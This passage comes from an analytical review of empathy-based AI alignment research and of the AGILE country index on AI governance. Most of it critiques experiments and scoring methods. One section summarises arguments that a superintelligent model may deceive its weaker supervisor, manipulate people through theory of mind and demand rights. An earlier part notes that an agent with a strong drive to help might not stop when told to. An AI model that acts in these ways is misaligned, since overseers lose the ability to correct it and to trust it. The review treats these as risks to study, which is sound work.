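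*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a conflict between helping and causing damage. Lu is listed second, but a note marks Haibo Tong, Lu and Yinqian Sun as equal contributors, which the bibliographies do not show. The task comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can smash any vats next to it. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step, but gets no reward from the environment for rescuing anyone or sparing a vat.

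The motive to do so comes from what the authors call self-imagination. The agent invents many random reward functions and uses its own experience to estimate how well it could do under each from any position. It can enter a vat itself and get stuck, so it learns that being trapped is bad for almost any purpose. It then applies these estimates to the other agent's position. For each action, the empathy bonus is the average of

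Q(other's state, action) − Q(other's state, doing nothing)

over all the imagined reward functions, where Q is the estimated value. Smashing an occupied vat gives the other agent more it could do, so the bonus is positive. A similar calculation for the agent's own position produces a penalty for damage. Two weights set the importance of rescue and damage relative to the task.

An advantage of this design is that the agent doesn't have to know what the trapped person wants. The team compared it with ordinary DQN and Empathy DQN in six layouts. DQN took the quickest route and rescued people only when doing so fit its own task, while Empathy DQN rescued people near its route but did badly when a rescue required a detour. The figures below come from a separate test by Tong and colleagues and compare the full method with training on the task reward alone, which amounts to ordinary DQN.

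| Layout and measure | Task reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Basic layout, empty vat: vats left intact | 4% | 99% |
| C-shaped layout, empty vats: vats left intact | 50% | 67% |
| Person trapped off the direct route: people rescued | 0% | 99.8% |
| Detour needed to spare an extra vat: people rescued | 3.5% | 99.7% |

The rescue results are strong, but the damage results are less consistent. In the C-shaped layout, a third of the empty vats were still smashed on average, although the authors say their method avoided side effects in all six layouts. Where someone was trapped, adding the damage penalty to the empathy bonus made almost no difference.

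Both experiments support only the conclusion that an agent can learn to help another, even when this somewhat hinders its own task, if its reward includes a term for the other's condition. They do not show that the agent understands morality. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on understanding human morality, which fits poorly with a title about alignment with human values.

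In the grids, the agent is given the other agent's location, rescue is always welcome, and the only things it can damage are vats. In real cases, people may refuse help or have conflicting interests. The experiments also leave out human control, the condition Lu put first. None tests whether an agent would stop a rescue when a person told it to, and a stronger drive to help could make it less likely to stop.

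### Aligning humans and AI with each other

The group extended these ideas to AI more capable than people. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2025) begins with the familiar problem that people cannot reliably grade the work of a system that far surpasses them. Some researchers hope to use weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. Zeng, Lu and their 14 co-authors argue that a stronger model may deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligence may have no motive to keep learning from a supervisor.

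They therefore propose combining two kinds of alignment. External oversight would set fixed limits, use automated, interpretable tests to find where an AI's values have gone wrong, and leave the final decision to humans. Intrinsic alignment would give the AI a sense of self, theory of mind and empathy, so that it cared about people's welfare without being told to. They want to start while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child.

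Rules and empathy are each meant to make up for a weakness in the other. An AI can obey rules without understanding why harm matters, while empathy alone cannot settle a moral dilemma the way people would prefer. The authors also recognise that theory of mind can help an AI manipulate people as well as understand them, which is one of their reasons for keeping oversight.

Their most distinctive claim, which also appears in Zeng's slides, is that human values must adapt too. They see no good reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to demand rights. They therefore argue that humans and AI should work out shared values together, starting with the symbiosis principles. They concede that harmony isn't guaranteed and that the whole effort would fail if either side failed.

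If human values are supposed to change, however, it becomes hard to tell whether an AI is aligned. If people come to accept something that a superintelligence wants, they might have learned from it or been manipulated by it, and their agreement would look the same in both cases. The paper's safeguards are fixed limits and a final human decision. But the limits are also meant to adapt as values change, and the people making the decision are the ones whose values may have shifted. The paper does not specify who would settle a lasting disagreement.

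The case for empathy also needs more evidence than the paper offers. The paper reports no experiments of its own and cites the two altruism studies as early demonstrations of moral intuition and reasoning. The agents in those studies helped because their rewards favoured it, in grid worlds where they could not rewrite their goals or outwit their designers. Such experiments cannot show whether empathy would survive a large increase in ability, which is the central question for superalignment. The proposal to combine empathy with oversight is still sensible, because it doesn't rely on either one working perfectly.

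The paper calls alignment through human feedback "very misleading", arguing that today's AI processes information without understanding it. But Lu has co-authored two resources for aligning language models with human judgements and rules.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *STREAM*, describe an online platform that collects moral judgements about everyday situations from people and language models. At the time, it had collected 12,498 judgements from 51 people. On 120 scenarios, GPT-4 came closest to the majority views of a group of educated Chinese adults aged 18 to 44, with a correlation of 0.64, but all the models differed noticeably from the human group.

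The Chinese value corpus CVC, since renamed, contains 257,609 short rules of conduct based on China's official "core socialist values". *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reviewed 36,000 of them. Training on situations built from these rules raised two small models' scores on a Chinese moral test by 3 and 13 percentage points compared with training on the abstract values alone. The higher scores show only that the models agreed more with that test's idea of morality, which not everyone shares.

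## Scoring countries on AI governance

The AGILE Index, on which Lu is second author after Zeng, scores countries on AI governance. Its latest edition, from July 2025, covers 40 countries. The first, from February 2024, covered 14: the G7, Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Zeng and colleagues started from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". AI can harm society if there is too little governance, and innovation suffers if there is too much. The 2025 edition has four pillars, divided into 17 dimensions and 43 indicators. The averages below compare its high-income and middle-income countries.

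| Pillar | Indicators | Examples | High-income average | Middle-income average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | 9 | AI papers, patents, data centres, investment | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 4 | Reported AI incidents, general quality of government | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 13 | Strategies, laws, standards, international agreements | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 17 | Public trust in AI, women's share of researchers, open models | 43 | 46 |

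The figures on development come from bibliographies, patent records and lists of supercomputers and data centres. The general measures of government come from World Bank and United Nations indices, and most of the data on public attitudes comes from Ipsos surveys. The team collected the data on strategies and laws itself by searching public documents. The first edition took many of its figures from another ranking, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which the second edition no longer uses.

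### From raw data to a score

Each raw figure x becomes a score between 0 and 100 through the formula

score = 25 × (x − m) / s + 50

where m is the average across countries and s measures how widely they are spread. Results above 100 or below 0 move to the nearest limit. Both reports call s the variance, but the first edition's worked example uses the standard deviation, which is the variance's square root. Dividing by the variance there would have left every country within about a point of 50.

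That example uses the number of important machine-learning systems each country had produced. China had 44, the average was 32.1 and the standard deviation was 67.0, so its simple score is 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50, or about 54.

The United States has 255 systems, so many that countries with few systems look almost alike on the same scale. Zeng and colleagues therefore score the countries in rounds. Each time, they set the leaders aside and recalculate the average and spread for the rest.

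| Country | Systems | Simple score | Score after the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 15 |

The written method does not fully explain these results. Without the United States, the formula gives China about 86, but the table lists 65, about three quarters of that. The same fraction fits the scores for Britain and Canada, and one half fits those for Germany and France in the next round. The team apparently scaled down the scores in each later round, which is reasonable, but anyone trying to reproduce the index would have to guess this step.

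The score for a country's total is averaged with a score for the same figure relative to population or GDP. Indicator scores are averaged into dimension scores, dimension scores into pillar scores, and pillar scores into the final score. Some dimensions are rescaled so that their mean is 50. In 2024 China scored 82 for governance effectiveness and 68.5 overall, so its other three pillars must have averaged about 64.

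In the 2025 edition, the team fills in a country's missing data by adjusting its figure from the previous year for average growth across countries. If there is no earlier figure, the team uses the country's score on related measures. These estimates matter most for inclusivity, where three of the five indicators rely wholly on an OECD dataset that is likely to have gaps for non-members such as China and India.

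### The 2025 results

China came first and the United States second. In 2024, the United States had led with 72.3 points to China's 68.5. Both were in the top tier, above 60 points, along with Germany. The Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden were among the countries scoring between 50 and 60. Scores varied most on development, from 9.2 to 94.2, and on governance instruments, from 10.7 to 99.9.

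All 40 countries had a national AI strategy, including South Africa, which had none in the first edition. Twenty-six had passed or were drafting a comprehensive AI law, and 11 had rules for particular uses of AI, mainly self-driving vehicles and generative AI. Every country except the United States and Israel had signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This explanation fits their scoring rules poorly, because they cite the United States as an example of a country that gets full marks for comprehensive AI rules, with some in force and more in development. China was still drafting its law, and drafting normally earns half marks.

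Legislation is also only one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars, so losing every mark for it would lower a country's score by about 3.6 points, slightly less than the American lead in 2024. The repeal may have lowered other scores too. But the second edition also had new indicators, new data and 26 more countries, which changed the averages behind every relative score. These changes could just as easily have moved the two leaders.

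Some apparent trends between the editions come from changes in method. In the first edition, governance papers made up 3% to 4% of AI publications. The second gives 10.4% for 2020 and about 14% for 2024. Growth cannot explain the 10.4% figure, because 2020 was before the first edition appeared. The second edition used different search rules, counting AI papers with words such as "privacy" or "transparency" in the title, which would include many purely technical papers.

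### What the total rewards

The index is based on the principle that governance should match AI development, but its final score does not measure that match. The score is an average, so a country with 90 for development and 10 for instruments scores the same as one with 50 for each. By the index's own principle, the first country should lose points for the mismatch. The 2025 report comes closer to the index's stated purpose in a separate grouping, which lists Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as countries whose governance lags behind their AI.

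Weighting the pillars equally also gives the indicators very unequal weights. Reported incidents are the only indicator in their dimension, which is half of the governance environment pillar, so they nominally count for 1/8 of the total score. Whether a country has a comprehensive AI law counts for about 1/84. Neither report gives a reason for this difference or shows how the ranking would change under other weights.

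The incident count is a poor choice for such a large role in the scoring. A country with more incidents gets a lower score, but the main source, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, finds incidents through news reports. Countries with a large, free press will tend to have more incidents on record, and a government that suppresses bad news could improve its score. In the first edition, the United States accounted for 67% of the incidents in the databases and China for 9.3%. Zeng and colleagues wrote that this gap needed further investigation, but still used the counts in the scores. Comparing incidents with GDP corrects for the size of an economy but not for press freedom.

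The records also change. The first edition counted 4,409 incidents worldwide in 2023, but the growth rate in the second edition implies about 3,900 for that year.

Scores for governance instruments mostly depend on whether a document or institution exists. A published strategy earns 100 points and no strategy earns 0, and all 40 countries now score the same on this indicator. Another indicator requires measurable targets or workable plans, but it does not measure whether the government carried them out. European Union members got full marks for the AI Act, although most of its obligations did not yet apply when data collection ended in March 2025. South Korea got half marks because its law had passed but not taken effect.

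The coding of laws has improved. In 2024 the team listed India's Information Technology Act of 2000 among national laws relevant to AI, but the 2025 rules normally exclude such general laws.

The effectiveness pillar covers indicators such as school mathematics scores, Google searches about AI, open models, the number of papers on governance and public trust. These may be good things for a country to have, but none shows that a rule prevented harm. Public trust is especially ambiguous, since people may trust AI because it is well governed or because they have heard little about its failures. Trust was generally higher in poorer countries, which helps explain why the middle-income group scored slightly better on effectiveness despite having far fewer governance instruments.

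The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a rival project, is more careful on this point. It also assesses the quality of government frameworks and evidence of their implementation, and it acknowledges that a country engaged in serious violations may still score fairly well. Its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not measure whether policies achieve their aims, and reports an independent statistical audit before publication. The AGILE reports include no such audit.

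The reports also have no section on limitations, though the 2025 report warns that inferring researchers' gender from their names can produce errors. The first edition compares AGILE with six other evaluation systems, but rates them largely on how well they cover AGILE's own dimensions, which strongly favors AGILE. Outside comment has been mild. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presents AGILE as the latest of several indices that differ in focus, alongside those from Stanford, Oxford Insights and Tortoise.

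### A Chinese team scoring China

Chinese public money paid for the index, and Zeng sits on national committees for AI governance and AI ethics, so he helps advise one of the governments his team scores. The index is also useful publicity for China. In February 2024 a Chinese newspaper article, carried by Asia News Network as *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024), treated China's second place as a sign of its leading role.

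Nothing in the two reports suggests that the team altered figures in China's favour. Most of the data come from international bodies, the first edition put the United States ahead, and the second places China towards the lower end for general readiness to govern. The choice of what to count is the more realistic concern. Penalising reported incidents and rewarding public trust both favour China over the United States, and the team decides which laws and institutions qualify. Each decision may have good reasons behind it, but outsiders would need to repeat the coding to know how much these decisions affect the ranking.

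The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published another Chinese index, the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, in July 2026. It ranked China second behind the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Chinese teams therefore do not always rank China first, but the comparison is limited because the two indices cover different years and use different methods.

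### The World Internet Conference report

The incident data reappear in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and dozens of experts from companies and universities contributed or commented.

The report's 14-person writing group includes "Lu Enmeng", the third of five names listed under Beijing-AISI, CASIA and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Eleven of the 14 had worked on at least one edition of AGILE, so it is unsurprising that the report uses AGILE's analysis. The credit does not show which passages Lu wrote, and the report's positions are those of the group and the conference.

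The report puts safety first among its aims and deals with three sources of danger: rapid and unpredictable technical change, the misuse of widely available AI, and major global risks that countries should prepare for. Most of its early evidence is about present harms, such as the 11,079 cyber incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year and a 118% rise in deepfake activity in 2024.

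The report also describes a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on AGILE's analysis of the OECD data. It presents this increase as growth in risk. But AI was also getting far more press attention by 2024, so the true increase in harm could be much smaller. The figure is also of little use for judging catastrophic risks, because the worst of them would have no past incidents to count.

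The main proposal is a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. The report's case is that AI's effects cross borders while rules remain fragmented, and that countries at different stages of development need a fair say. It builds on steps the UN has already taken, including an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, and looks to four existing systems for models:

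- The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical help.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments regular scientific assessments.
- The World Trade Organization settles disputes under common rules.
- The World Health Organization has binding rules on reporting epidemics.

The climate panel is the easiest of these to copy, since it needs no power over governments. Nuclear inspection is harder to apply to AI because it relies on finding scarce physical material, while anyone with the files can copy an AI model. The trade body is also a warning, because its appeals court stopped working at the end of 2019 after the United States blocked new judges. A UN system for AI would face the same problem if a leading AI power refused to take part.

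Zeng and colleagues recognise that geopolitical rivalry is an obstacle, but their account of it is one-sided. They criticise export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking, and they present China's governance initiatives favourably. The report closes with a vision of "a community with a shared future for humankind", a standard phrase of Chinese foreign policy. They also describe American, European and company safety frameworks without hostility, so the report is a useful survey even for readers who reject its politics.
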